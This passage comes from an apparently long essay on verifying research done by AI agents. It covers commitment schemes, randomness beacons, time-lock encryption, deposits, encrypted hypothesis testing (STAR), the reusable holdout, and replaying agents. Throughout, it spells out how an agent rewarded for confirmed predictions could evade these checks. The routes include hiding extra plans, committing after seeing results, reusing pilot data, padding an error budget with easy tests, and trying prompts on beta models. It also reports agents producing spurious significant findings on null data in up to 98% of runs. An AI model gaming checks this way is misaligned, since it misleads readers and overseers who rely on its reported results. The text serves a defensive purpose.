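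4. When that value appears, a fixed formula combines it with the hash of the commitment to select the questions.
5. Each server returns a signed receipt that states when the commitment arrived and which questions the formula selected.
6. The company reveals those questions and their salts. Anyone can then check the receipts, the selection and the openings without contacting a server, and a selected question without an opening fails the audit.

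The signed round number lets the servers agree on a beacon value without communicating. When the researchers delayed some submissions by up to three seconds and left out the round number, three servers assigned two different beacon values to the same commitment in 211 of 420 trials. In 630 trials with the round number included, all servers that accepted a commitment assigned it the same value.

A dishonest company could still register the same data several times. Changing the order of the questions, the salts or one dummy question produces a different hash and therefore a different sample. The company can then publish only the receipts for a sample that misses the flaws. If ten of 1,000 questions are bad and 100 are revealed, a single honest draw misses all ten with a probability of 0.35. With five hidden attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses them all is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^5, or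 0.88. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of many plans produces a lucky p-value. If fifty questions are bad, five attempts raise the chance of missing them all only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

NoCherry's defence is the name rule, under which a server registers at most one commitment under each name and refuses a second one with a different hash. Whoever relies on the audit chooses the name and the list of required servers beforehand, then demands a receipt for the same commitment from every server on the list. One honest server is enough, because it will sign only one commitment under the name. The company then cannot get all the receipts for a second commitment, even if every other server colludes with it. If the company registers one commitment with some honest servers and a different one with others, neither will have a full set of receipts.

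The company could still abandon a bad draw, because it sees which questions the beacon has selected before it forwards any receipts. It could withhold them, claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because 14 of 140 trials in the researchers' tests did not complete at all three servers, even with the more reliable way of setting the round number.

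After the selection round, the auditor therefore asks every required server what it has registered under the agreed name. If a server returns a commitment signed by the company, the audit uses that commitment, and the company fails unless it supplies everything needed to verify it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old one. An entry without the company's signature doesn't count, so a malicious server can't frame an innocent company. However, a genuine fault at one server can make an honest audit fail.

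Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments rather than prove them, and have not yet reported results from a real deployment. They also acknowledge that the rule does not protect someone who accepts any name or key the company puts forward.

The name rule would suit a developer that assigns research tasks to an agent. When the developer assigns the comparison of A and B, it also sets the name under which the agent must register its plan. Afterwards the developer queries the servers, and an agent that registered a plan but didn't report the result because it disliked it has failed the task. The rule would help a journal less, because a journal usually first learns of an experiment when the paper arrives, and by then the agent may have tried twenty names.

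Readers could also use the beacon to pick a random tenth of an agent's commitments and require the agent to open them. An agent with 1,000 commitments could then still keep most of them secret, which it might have good reasons to do. If ten of the closed plans were further attempts at the question the agent claims to have settled, the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

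The name rule does not prevent repeated runs. In NoCherry, the beacon value and the commitment determine the sample, so repeating the calculation always gives the same questions. But a new run of an experiment gives new data, so an agent with one registered plan under one agreed name can rerun the experiment until it passes.

### Opening every plan on a set date

Time-lock encryption prevents the agent from keeping a plan closed. The agent publishes an encrypted copy of the plan, rather than only a hash, and anyone can decrypt it after a chosen date. Karamuk and colleagues cite one such scheme, tlock, which works with the beacon network that NoCherry uses. The network's members jointly sign each round, and nobody can produce the signature early unless enough of them conspire. The agent can encrypt a plan so that the signature of a particular future round will unlock it. With a round every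 three seconds, a date 180 days ahead is 5,184,000 rounds away.

On that date, all the plans open whether or not the agent cooperates. The Open Science Framework's four-year limit on secrecy has a similar effect, but depends on the organisation that runs it. Time-lock encryption depends on the beacon network instead. If too many members collude, they can read the plans early, and if the network shuts down before the date, the plans may never open.

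This method also helps against an agent that uses multiple identities, because the text of each plan becomes public. A reader can search the opened plans for ones that use the same base model, seeds and test set. If one key was used to sign a prediction that A would win, and another to sign a prediction that B would win on exactly the same twenty training runs, it hardly matters that nobody can prove who held the second key. An agent can reword its plans to make the search harder, but plans that share data must still describe the same experiment.

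The agent could encrypt gibberish, since nobody can inspect the contents beforehand. Readers would discover this on the opening date and could count the entry as a failed plan. The agent could also encrypt one plan and publish ordinary hashes of nineteen others, so readers have to require a time-locked commitment for every result they accept. The opening date also has to fall before the agent collects its reward. If a paper appears in March and the failed plans open in September, the false confirmation can spread for six months, and a training process may already have reinforced the behaviour that produced it.

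No plan can stay secret forever under this scheme. A company that wants to protect an untested idea could choose a distant opening date, but the later the plan is opened, the less useful the opening is to readers.

### Deposits on unopened plans

A deposit penalizes the agent for leaving plans unopened. The agent pays an amount D when it publishes a commitment and gets it back if it opens the plan by the deadline, whatever the verdict. Otherwise, it loses the money. An entry fee, by contrast, isn't refunded when the agent discloses its failures.

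To see how large D must be, let R be the reward for one confirmed answer to a question and c the cost of running one more experiment. An agent with a single null plan opens it in any case and recovers its deposit. Its expected reward is αR. With two independent null plans, the expected reward is

[1 − (1 − α)²] × R = αR + α(1 − α)R.

The second plan therefore adds α(1 − α)R. In return, the agent pays for another experiment and forfeits one deposit, because it has to keep one plan closed to hide that there were two. The second plan stops paying when

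D + c ≥ α(1 − α)R.

At α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 4.75% of the reward. If a confirmed result is worth $10,000 and a run costs $75, a deposit of $400 is enough. A third plan would cost the same but add only α(1 − α)²R to the expected reward, and each later plan would add less, so a deposit that deters the second plan also deters the rest.

Opposite predictions require a larger deposit. Suppose the agent knows that one method is better but not which, and the experiment has 80% power. One plan would succeed about 40% of the time, and a pair of opposite plans about 80%. The second plan is therefore worth 0.4R, more than eight times as much as before, and it needs no extra run because both plans use the same data. The deposit would have to be at least 40% of the reward.

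Deposits have a major advantage over logs because they don't depend on identity. An agent must make twenty deposits for twenty plans, whether it uses one key or twenty. But readers must reject commitments without a deposit and must not let a single deposit cover a whole Merkle tree. The deadline for opening plans must also come before the reward. Otherwise, the agent could open its successful plan, collect the reward, and then open the failed ones to recover its deposits.

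A deposit restrains an agent only if losing it lowers the agent's reward. If the developer pays the deposits and training rewards only confirmed predictions, the agent will learn to make too many commitments and the developer will lose the deposits. A developer that gives one point for each confirmed prediction could subtract 0.05 points for each commitment the agent never opens. This wouldn't require a blockchain, since the developer can log every commitment the agent makes. Public deposits are mainly useful for restraining the developer, because it is the one that loses money.

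Fines are an alternative to deposits, but they depend on catching someone. Karamuk and colleagues consider a party that gains G if one bad item escapes an audit and loses L if the audit finds it, which happens with probability p. Cheating brings no expected gain if p is at least G/(G + L). At p = 0.10, the loss must be at least nine times the gain. If the party can make five hidden attempts, the audit succeeds only if all five samples contain the bad item. That happens once in 100,000 cases, so the loss would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. A deposit avoids this problem because the agent forfeits it for every plan it doesn't open, whether or not anyone finds out what the plan contained.

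### Counting every unopened plan as a failure

If readers can see how many commitments an agent has made, they can treat each unopened one as a failed attempt at the question under discussion. The agent then gains nothing by hiding a failure, because readers already assume it happened.

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) shows why this rule is sensible. In its model, an analyst always wants to reject the null hypothesis, and a decision-maker wants a valid test. The analyst can withhold results but can't falsify them, which matches our assumption about the agent. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, so the analyst can always claim that a missing one was never available. Before seeing any data, the analyst may send the decision-maker a message, such as a plan.

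One of their examples has ten possible results, such as estimates of the same effect from ten experimental sites. Each has a 50% to 90% chance of being available to the analyst. If the decision-maker accepts whatever the analyst chooses to report, the test rejects a true null hypothesis nearly half the time instead of 5%. If she insists on all ten results, the test is valid, but all ten are available only about 2% of the time, so she would nearly always miss even a huge effect.

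A plan solves this problem by having the analyst declare in advance which results will be available and promise to report them all. The decision-maker then applies the most powerful test for that set, but does not reject the null hypothesis if any promised result is missing. This keeps the error rate at exactly 5% and detects real effects far more often than the best rule without a plan.

Kasy and Spiess prove a general version of this. The decision-maker does best by letting the analyst choose any valid test of the full data beforehand, then assuming the worst about whatever the analyst leaves out. Under this rule, reporting an additional result can never hurt the analyst. The analyst should write the plan because it may know which hypotheses are promising and which experiments are feasible. An earlier version of the model, in *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022), includes a cost for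 reporting each result. In that version, a plan is worth requiring when the analyst has many possible tests to choose from, as an agent that can devise thousands of analyses clearly does, or when the decision-maker is sufficiently uncertain how many tests the analyst has. When the analyst has few tests and little private information, the decision-maker may do better without a plan.

The model assumes that the analyst sends one message and that the decision-maker receives it before the data exist. An agent with a thousand secret commitments breaks this assumption because it chooses which one to reveal after seeing the results. The decision-maker is then no better off than if there had been no plan. Assuming the worst about unopened plans helps her only if she knows they exist, whether from a log, an agreed name or a list of deposits.

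The rule will sometimes penalize honest agents, for example when a run crashes or a salt goes missing. Under a Bonferroni correction, the penalty is small. One lost plan among twenty lowers the threshold for the others from 0.05/19 to 0.05/20. If the agent still has the salt, it can open the plan and explain the crash, but the plan still counts towards m, so the penalty remains.

An agent that runs a single plan repeatedly leaves no unopened commitments to count. To detect the repeated runs, readers need either a record of the experiments themselves or a plan that ties the result to one particular run.

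## Running the experiment before committing to it

An agent can tie a plan to a particular run by naming the run's random seeds in advance. A seed is a number from which a program derives all its random choices, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. With the same code, data and hardware, the same seed gives the same result, or very nearly. An agent can therefore train models with seeds 1–10 before it writes a plan that names those seeds, so that it already knows how the official run will turn out.

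The protocol allows this because a timestamp on the plan doesn't prove that the experiment came later. Timestamping the results as well doesn't help. If the plan is dated Tuesday and the results Thursday, the agent could still have had the results on Monday. Yamada, who calls the practice PARKing (preregistering after the results are known), concluded that journals and reviewers had no way to detect it. The dates on shared data files prove little, because a researcher can alter them by resetting the computer's clock.

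Peeking also gets past the safeguards against hidden plans. The agent needs only one commitment and opens it, so a public log contains no unopened commitments and the agent gets every deposit back.

### Why computational research is most exposed

A psychologist who runs a study before registering it must either lie about when the participants came in or recruit new ones and risk a different result. An agent that trains models has an easier option. It can train the twenty models in private, delete the logs, commit to a plan that predicts the outcome, and train them again with the same seeds. The agent has to run the experiment twice, but the second set of logs is genuine and dated after the timestamp.

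Even without such a scheme, an agent sees the result before committing if it debugs its analysis script on the real data and then hashes the script. Trying the script on simulated data, as Lakens recommends, avoids this.

*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that once preregistration becomes a goal in itself, some scientists will inevitably preregister after seeing their results, and that this fraud will be easy to conceal. For an agent that earns a point for each confirmed commitment, preregistration is a goal in itself from the start.

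### False confirmation and false foresight

Peeking can lead readers to believe something false. Suppose an agent tries twenty configurations of method A, none of which is actually better than method B. It picks the one with the best result, commits to the prediction that this configuration beats B, and "tests" the prediction on the same data. The prediction passes if at least one of the twenty configurations does. With independent results, that happens 64% of the time, the same rate as if the agent had committed to twenty plans and hidden nineteen. If the agent commits only after seeing the best configuration pass, it will never record a failure.

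Peeking can also mislead readers about the agent when the result is true, a problem called false foresight. If A really is better and the agent has already seen this, its "prediction" is correct and will hold up in replication. Readers are wrong only to think that the agent foresaw it.

A reader might wonder whether an agent has a theory that always identifies the better of two methods or is guessing. If each experiment has 80% power, the agent with the theory will see 80% of its predictions confirmed and the guesser about 40%. Each confirmation should therefore double the odds that the agent has the theory, and ten in a row should multiply them by 1,024. But if the agent ran the experiments first and then registered predictions that matched the results, it would have ten confirmations with or without the theory, so the odds should not change. A reader who doesn't know the agent did this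 will trust the theory and any untested predictions far too much.

The two harms need different remedies. Yamada's proposal to rerun registered experiments in outside laboratories works well against false confirmations but does nothing against false foresight, because a true result replicates no matter when the agent learned of it.

### What a pilot may share with the final test

An agent can legitimately look at data in a pilot study before writing its plan, if it discloses the pilot and tests the plan on separate data. A pilot shows whether the code works, how much the scores vary and which ideas deserve a full experiment.

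A pilot can greatly improve a plan. Suppose one of the twenty configurations is better, by enough that a full experiment would detect it 80% of the time. An agent that tests a random configuration will get a confirmation about 9% of the time, and more than half of those confirmations will be false. If it first runs a full-sized pilot on each configuration, the better one scores highest about 72% of the time. If the agent then tests the top scorer on fresh data, it gets a confirmation about 59% of the time, and only about 2% of those confirmations are false. If none of the twenty is better, the top scorer passes the fresh test only 5% of the time.

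The trouble starts when the pilot data also count towards the final test. An agent might try each configuration on seeds 1–5, choose the best, run it on seeds 6–10 and analyse all ten together so as not to waste the first five. Let X be the chosen configuration's result in the pilot and Y its result on the fresh half, both measured in standard errors. The result for all the data is

Z = (X + Y)/√2 = √0.5 × X + √0.5 × Y,

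so the correlation between the pilot and final results is √0.5, or about 0.71. The test passes if Z exceeds 1.645, which means that X + Y must exceed 2.33. For a null configuration chosen without looking, X averages zero and this happens 5% of the time. But the best of twenty null configurations has an average X of 1.87, which leaves only 0.46 for the fresh half to supply. Chance alone supplies that much about 32% of the time. Allowing for the variation in X brings the rate of false confirmation to 34%, or roughly one in three.

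If the pilot accounts for a share s of the final data, the same reasoning applies with Z = √s × X + √(1 − s) × Y.

| Share of the final data used in the pilot | Chance that the best of 20 null configurations passes |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 47% |
| All | 64% |

Reusing even a tenth of the data nearly triples the error rate, and the overlap can be hard to see. If the agent trains new models with new seeds but scores them on the same GSM8K questions, a configuration that happened to suit those questions in the pilot will suit them again. New seeds show that the lead doesn't depend on luck in training, but the agent needs new questions to show that it extends to mathematics problems in general.

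### Drawing the seeds after the commitment

An experiment must have run after a certain time if it depends on a value that nobody could have known before then, just as a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper. Randomness beacons publish such values. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a prototype from NIST, the US standards agency, that issues 512 random bits every 60 seconds with a number, a time and a signature. Each release also contains the hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't change an old value unnoticed. Another beacon, CURBy, starts from photon measurements whose outcomes quantum mechanics makes impossible to predict. According to IEEE Spectrum, it takes about 15 million detection events to produce one 512-bit string.

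In the fine-tuning example, the agent would leave the seeds out of its plan and commit to a rule for obtaining them:

1. The plan names a future beacon value, such as the first one issued on the following day, and gives a formula for turning it into seeds.
2. The agent publishes the commitment c and gets its timestamp.
3. The beacon issues the value v.
4. The agent computes seed i as H(v ∥ c ∥ i) for each run and trains the models.
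5. Anyone can recompute the seeds from v and c and check that the agent used them.

The timestamp shows that the plan came before v, and the seeds show that the final runs came after it. The gap between the plan and v has to be long enough for the timestamping service to record the hash. If the service takes several hours to put the hash in a blockchain and the plan names a value due in ten minutes, the agent could read the value, try out various plans and then, before the block appears, commit to the one that worked.

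The same method can select test questions from a large pool or decide which patients in a trial receive the drug. Choosing seeds this way prevents the agent from trying the exact runs that will count in advance, so the best of twenty null configurations passes 5% of the time rather than 64%.

Readers have to trust that the beacon's operator didn't reveal v early or choose it to suit someone. They can reduce this risk by combining the values of several beacons. An operator who publishes last could still choose a value that steers the combination, so NIST's draft standard has each release commit to the random value in the next one. Because anyone can look up beacon values, NIST warns users never to use them as secret keys, and they would also be useless as salts.

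An agent can also try to get better seeds by committing to the same plan repeatedly. NIST's beacon issues 1,440 values a day, and an agent that commits twenty times gets twenty sets of seeds and again has a 64% chance of a false confirmation. The name rule described earlier would stop this. That rule does not make repeated runs pointless, but beacon seeds do, because a rerun with the same seeds gives almost the same scores. Small differences between runs on graphics processors could still change a very close result, so a verifier should rerun experiments with such results.

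### What the agent can still know about the outcome

Drawing new seeds after the agent commits doesn't stop it from estimating the result beforehand. The agent can train models on a thousand seeds of its own, find that A beats B in nearly every set of ten, and commit to that prediction before the beacon chooses the real seeds. If A is truly better, the prediction will probably come true. The beacon prevents the agent from picking seeds that give a false confirmation, but the agent can still present a result it already knew as a prediction.

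False confirmations can still occur when the pool of test questions is limited. Suppose the agent has scored all twenty configurations on every question in the pool and picked the best, and the beacon then selects half the questions for the official test. The correlation between the score on the pool and the score on the sample is again √0.5. If the claim is about mathematics problems in general, a null configuration chosen this way passes 34% of the time. Sampling a tenth of the pool lowers this to 14%, but also leaves the test with less power to detect a real difference. Generating new questions from the beacon value is a better solution. This is easy for artificial puzzles like the rows of coloured shapes that Luo and colleagues used, but much harder for exam questions that people have to write.

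### Preregistering for the next language model

Thomas and colleagues found a different source of data that doesn't exist yet. They consider research in which a language model labels texts and the researcher draws a conclusion from the labels. Such a researcher can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion he wants. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because he can run the model on his texts as often as he likes before registering. They propose four steps:

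1. Finalize the procedure on current models.
2. Preregister it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until the first eligible model comes out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The registration has to include the complete prompts, the model settings and how to treat unusable answers. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. Otherwise, the researcher could find a reason to skip any model that gave an unwanted result. Thomas and colleagues suggest fixing price limits and minimum benchmark scores, and deciding beforehand what to do when a company launches a new family of models.

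They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The true share of AI reviews is presumably zero, because language models were not yet widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. The later day is lower about half the time, so a researcher who claimed that a treatment between the two days reduced eating would be wrong.

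Thomas and colleagues used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations. Some configurations included a hint about the desired answer, such as a suggestion that polished wording could be a sign of AI. Others included worked examples, presented ten items at once or changed how randomly the model chose its words. They called a configuration a hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or to judge the later day to be lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration crossed the threshold on the next model to come out.

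| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Number of hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

A researcher could try to choose a hack that is likely to keep working on later models. Thomas and colleagues simulated one researcher who registers the configuration that scores highest on the latest model, and another who registers the one that has worked on the most models so far. The next model still blocked at least 60% of the hacks.

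To test whether the protocol also blocks genuine findings, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. A new model detected these effects again about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next model.

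They also followed their own protocol. They preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, after testing 14 of the models, and xAI's Grok 4.20 became the confirmatory model. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the model just before Grok, and six of them failed on Grok. The registration had not listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models, but this hardly matters because, according to their published scores, all five hacks of GPT 5.3, the model before GPT 5.4, also failed on Grok.

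### How much the test of this protocol shows

All seven cases in the preregistered test compare the same two models, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. The retrospective figures are larger, but with only 100 food diaries, a model that tossed a coin for each pair would reach the 53% threshold 31% of the time. A "hack" of such a model would be luck, and 69% of these hacks would fail on the next coin-tossing model, close to the 72.7% failure rate that Thomas and colleagues observed.

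Their scores suggest that luck explains much of the diary result. Across all models and configurations, 44 of the 184 usable scores reached 53%, so a configuration picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time. Configurations that had worked on the previous model were almost no more likely to succeed. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a score of 59%, and only two of the 184 reached that. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect shifts of about three points in a small sample. They also tried other thresholds and found that the protocol blocked most hacks unless the threshold was very low, though a high threshold leaves few hacks to count. The diary task therefore shows that lucky results disappear on a new model, as they should, but provides little evidence about prompts that create a strong bias.

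The peer reviews are more informative, because a model that never mistook a person for an AI would score zero every time. Only 12% of the scores reached the 3% threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so some of the bias was real and lasting. When Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at once, each wrongly flagged some of them, and Sonnet wrongly flagged up to 13%. If a researcher had registered only for Anthropic's models, the protocol would have blocked only four of eight hacks. Thomas and colleagues report that it blocked at least half the hacks for each company alone, and warn that these samples are small.

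An optimizing agent would also search harder than the simulated researchers, who chose among 11 configurations. It could test thousands of prompts on every existing model and register one that biased them all. New models resemble old ones far more than new random seeds resemble old seeds, so such a prompt might well work on the next release. Once the agent revealed its plan, readers would notice a prompt that openly told the model what to answer, but they might miss a subtle one.

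A model may also be available before the release date that a plan relies on. Thomas and colleagues write that the later models did not exist when they registered. OpenRouter, the marketplace through which they ran the models, lists 31 March as the release date of Grok 4.20 in *xAI* (2026). But xAI had opened a public beta in mid-February, according to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026). Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) shows that the benchmarking company had run its full set of tests on a beta version by 13 March. The beta may have differed from the model that Thomas and colleagues used, since Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, lists a further version from 7 April. Nothing suggests that the researchers looked at the model early, and they followed the release rule they had registered. But an agent that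 wanted an early look could have tried its prompts on the beta twelve days before the registration.

Like a timestamp, a release date shows only that a model was available by then. An agent that works for a model developer may have access months before the public does. The eligibility rule should therefore exclude any model that the agent or its operator could have used before the commitment, even as a test version, and favour models from other companies.

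Thomas and colleagues recommend that autonomous research systems adopt their protocol whenever they use a language model for analysis. An agent whose experiments take minutes would have to wait days for each verdict, but it could work on other plans in the meantime. As with the beacon, an agent could defeat the protocol's purpose by committing to many plans and opening only one. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not help, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack.

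Both methods require an experiment that can produce new data after the commitment. They don't work on fixed datasets, such as historical stock returns, a finished survey or a hospital's patient files, so someone has to keep the agent from reading those before it commits.

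## Keeping the data sealed, and correcting for what the agent has seen

When the data already exist, someone can seal them and release only the results of tests, or let the agent look at the data and then correct its p-value for having looked.

### Logging access to the data

The simplest way to seal the data is to have a custodian hold it and record every access. If the log shows that the agent first opened the file after the timestamp on its plan, the agent hadn't seen that copy when it wrote the plan. A developer can easily keep such a log for an agent that works in a closed environment.

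When the data isn't sealed, agents tend to open it early. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave an agent the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and classified the steps of 2,944 runs. The agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps in 94% of the runs, and ran an analysis before saving any script in 97.9%. The prompt partly encouraged this.

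A log covers only the custodian's copy. The agent may have another copy, or its underlying model may have learned about the data in training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original paper, by the economists Card and Krueger, in 18.7% of its runs on the minimum-wage data.

Sealing a file also protects only one plan, because once the agent opens the file to run a committed test, it has seen the data behind every later plan that uses that file. This matters most for widely shared datasets. MIMIC-III, a public database of about 40,000 critical-care patients, has supported many studies. Each research group may correct for its own tests, but nobody corrects for the tests run by all the groups together.

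### Running tests on encrypted data

Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues (2019), in *STAR*, designed a system that lets researchers test hypotheses on data they never see. With MIMIC-III, it could work like this:

1. The data owner releases 30,000 patient records for anyone to explore and encrypts the other 10,000. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that anyone can add and multiply the encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer.
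2. The owner divides the decryption key among several servers, run for example by different universities. They can decrypt something only if they all take part.
3. The agent forms a hypothesis on the open records and chooses a test. On its own computer, it calculates the numerator and denominator of the test statistic from the encrypted records.
4. The agent sends both numbers, still encrypted, to the servers. Division is impractical under this kind of encryption, so the servers carry it out jointly, using a method that hides the inputs from each of them.
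5. The servers decrypt the result and enter it in a public log, with the name of the test and its position in the sequence.
6. An auditor reads the log up to that entry and works out whether the result passed the threshold that applied at the time.

The log also shows how many tests were run. An agent can write twenty plans for the sealed records, but it can't find out which succeeded without adding twenty entries to the log. Using several identities doesn't help, because all tests on a dataset share one error budget.

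### An error budget for a stream of tests

A Bonferroni correction needs to know how many tests there will be, and nobody knows how many researchers will use a public dataset. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore use α-investing, which sets the threshold for each test from the results of the earlier ones. The dataset starts with a "wealth" W of 0.05. The threshold for the next test is

α = W(1 − β) / (1 + W(1 − β)),

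with a maximum of 0.05, where β is the share of the wealth to hold back. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the test counts as a discovery and the wealth grows by a fixed amount γ. If it is above, the wealth falls by α/(1 − α). Below the maximum, this equals W(1 − β), so a failed test leaves the fraction β of the wealth.

Here is a run of three tests from the paper, with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.0125:

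| Test | Wealth before | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0361 | 0.0012 | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0448 | 0.2331 | No | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0116 | 0.0049 | Yes | 0.0281 |

(The paper prints 0.01 and 0.022 for the last two balances, but its own formula gives the figures above.)

The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran 64 tests on each of 100 synthetic datasets, and α-investing kept this rate at or below 5% even when the data were pure noise.

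An agent that submits every idea it has soon can't confirm anything. After nine failures in a row, the threshold for the tenth test is 0.00000014. Other researchers can't confirm much on that dataset either, so the servers may have to limit how many tests each researcher can run in a day. Unlike the budget, that limit depends on researchers' identities.

An agent rewarded for confirmed predictions could also exploit the way discoveries add to the wealth. If it first tests twenty hypotheses that are obviously true, its wealth rises to 0.30, and it can then test five false hypotheses at the full 5% threshold each. At least one of the five passes 23% of the time, compared with 4.8% if the agent had tested them at the start. The twenty true discoveries keep the overall share of false ones small, but that doesn't help a reader who cares only about the surprising result. Because the log is public,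 the reader can at least see the twenty easy tests.

### What STAR costs and whom it trusts

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues implemented four common tests: the t-test, Pearson's correlation, the chi-squared test and analysis of variance. They report that these cover more than 70% of the clinical trials in a collection of 1,828 medical studies. They used datasets of up to 10,000 rows and three to five servers, as far apart as the United States, Germany and Japan. Encrypting a dataset took less than 32 minutes, and each test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes. Each server cost about $110 a month. The encryption software could not yet split a key among servers, so the researchers simulated that step.

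Every published result reveals a little about the sealed data, and an agent could use that information to guess how a related test would turn out. STAR can limit this by publishing only whether each result was significant. The error budget still works as well, because it depends only on whether each test passed.

The data stay secret as long as one server follows the protocol. If the servers also keep the log, most of them have to be honest. The system also assumes that the data owner doesn't collude with the researcher, because an owner with the unencrypted records can run any number of tests in private and submit only those that will pass.

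An agent that produces its own data is both the data's owner and the researcher. In our fine-tuning example, the agent trains the twenty models and sees their scores, so encrypting the scores afterwards achieves nothing. The developer would have to have someone else train the models and encrypt the scores before the agent could read them.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) relies on a trusted party instead of encryption. The agent can freely use a training set, while the trusted party keeps a second set, the holdout, and answers queries about it. Each query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1. If the quantity is 1 for every example a model classifies correctly and 0 for the rest, the average is the model's accuracy.

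A query overfits when its average on the training set differs clearly from its true average, usually because the agent has fitted the model to accidents of the training data. The algorithm, called Thresholdout, deals with queries as follows:

1. The trusted party sets a tolerance, such as 0.04, adds a little random noise to it, and sets a budget B for the number of overfitted queries it will answer.
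2. For each query, it calculates the average on both sets and compares the difference with the tolerance, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is within the tolerance, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, draws new noise for the tolerance and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

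The threshold limits what the agent can learn. In step 3, the agent receives a number it could have calculated itself, so it learns only that the two averages are close. A simpler version of the algorithm shows why this matters. It answers only yes or no, and answers no at most B times in m queries, so the answers can form at most about m^B different patterns. The agent's next query can depend on the holdout only through those answers, so there are at most about m^B queries it could ask. If each of these queries, fixed in advance, would mislead with probability δ, the chance that the agent's actual query misleads is at most about m^B × δ. This is a Bonferroni correction over every path the agent might have taken. Since δ falls exponentially as the holdout grows, a large enough holdout can keep m^B × δ small.

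The answers in step 4 need noise because they reveal actual values from the holdout. The noise means that changing any single example would barely alter the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The agent therefore learns about the population but hardly anything about the individual examples, whose quirks it would need to overfit.

Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than one standard deviation in each. About 500 columns pass this check by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the holdout, because the analyst had already used the holdout to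 choose the columns. When the analyst could check the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the tolerance of 0.04. In a second simulation, where twenty of the columns carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

These simulations used less noise and a smaller tolerance than the mathematical guarantee requires. Suppose the trusted party wants 95% confidence that every answer to 1,000 queries is within five percentage points of the truth, while allowing for ten overfitted ones. The theorem then requires about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, but someone would want the guarantee when an agent is trying to overfit.

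A fast agent would also use up the budget quickly. If it sends one query a second and one in a hundred overfits, a budget of ten lasts about 17 minutes. More data helps, but only to a limited extent. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, the number of examples its efficient method needs grows with the square root of the number of queries, and no efficient method can do much better if it must answer arbitrary queries. Doubling the data therefore allows about four times as many queries. Thresholdout avoids this limit only for queries that don't overfit.

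Servan-Schreiber and colleagues object that everyone must trust the holder to keep the data secret and stop at the limit, and that the noise can change a test's outcome. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) extends the approach to a broader class of hypotheses. Under its proposal, scientists would explore one dataset freely and use the holdout only to confirm a hypothesis before publication.

### Replaying the agent

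Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent see all the data, and they correct its p-value afterwards. To show why a correction is needed, they simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included earnings and self-rated health and were each measured after six and twelve months. They asked each of four agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less on 54% of the simulated datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 88% and GPT-6 Luna on 98%.

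An agent that tested each of the eighteen measurements once and reported the best result would find a significant one about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent, and less often if they were correlated. The agents could also choose which participants to include and which characteristics to adjust for. The analyses were sound in themselves. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave a significant result only 4% to 6% of the time.

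An agent is a program, so a verifier can reset it and see what it would have chosen on different data. The correction works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, q, with a p-value, u. The verifier saves its code.
2. The verifier draws many random subsamples, each containing perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved code on them. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is u or less.
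3. The verifier resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with one of the subsamples. It does this hundreds of times, using both favourable and unfavourable subsamples.
4. Each replay describes the analysis it has chosen. It then reads the original description and states whether the two match.
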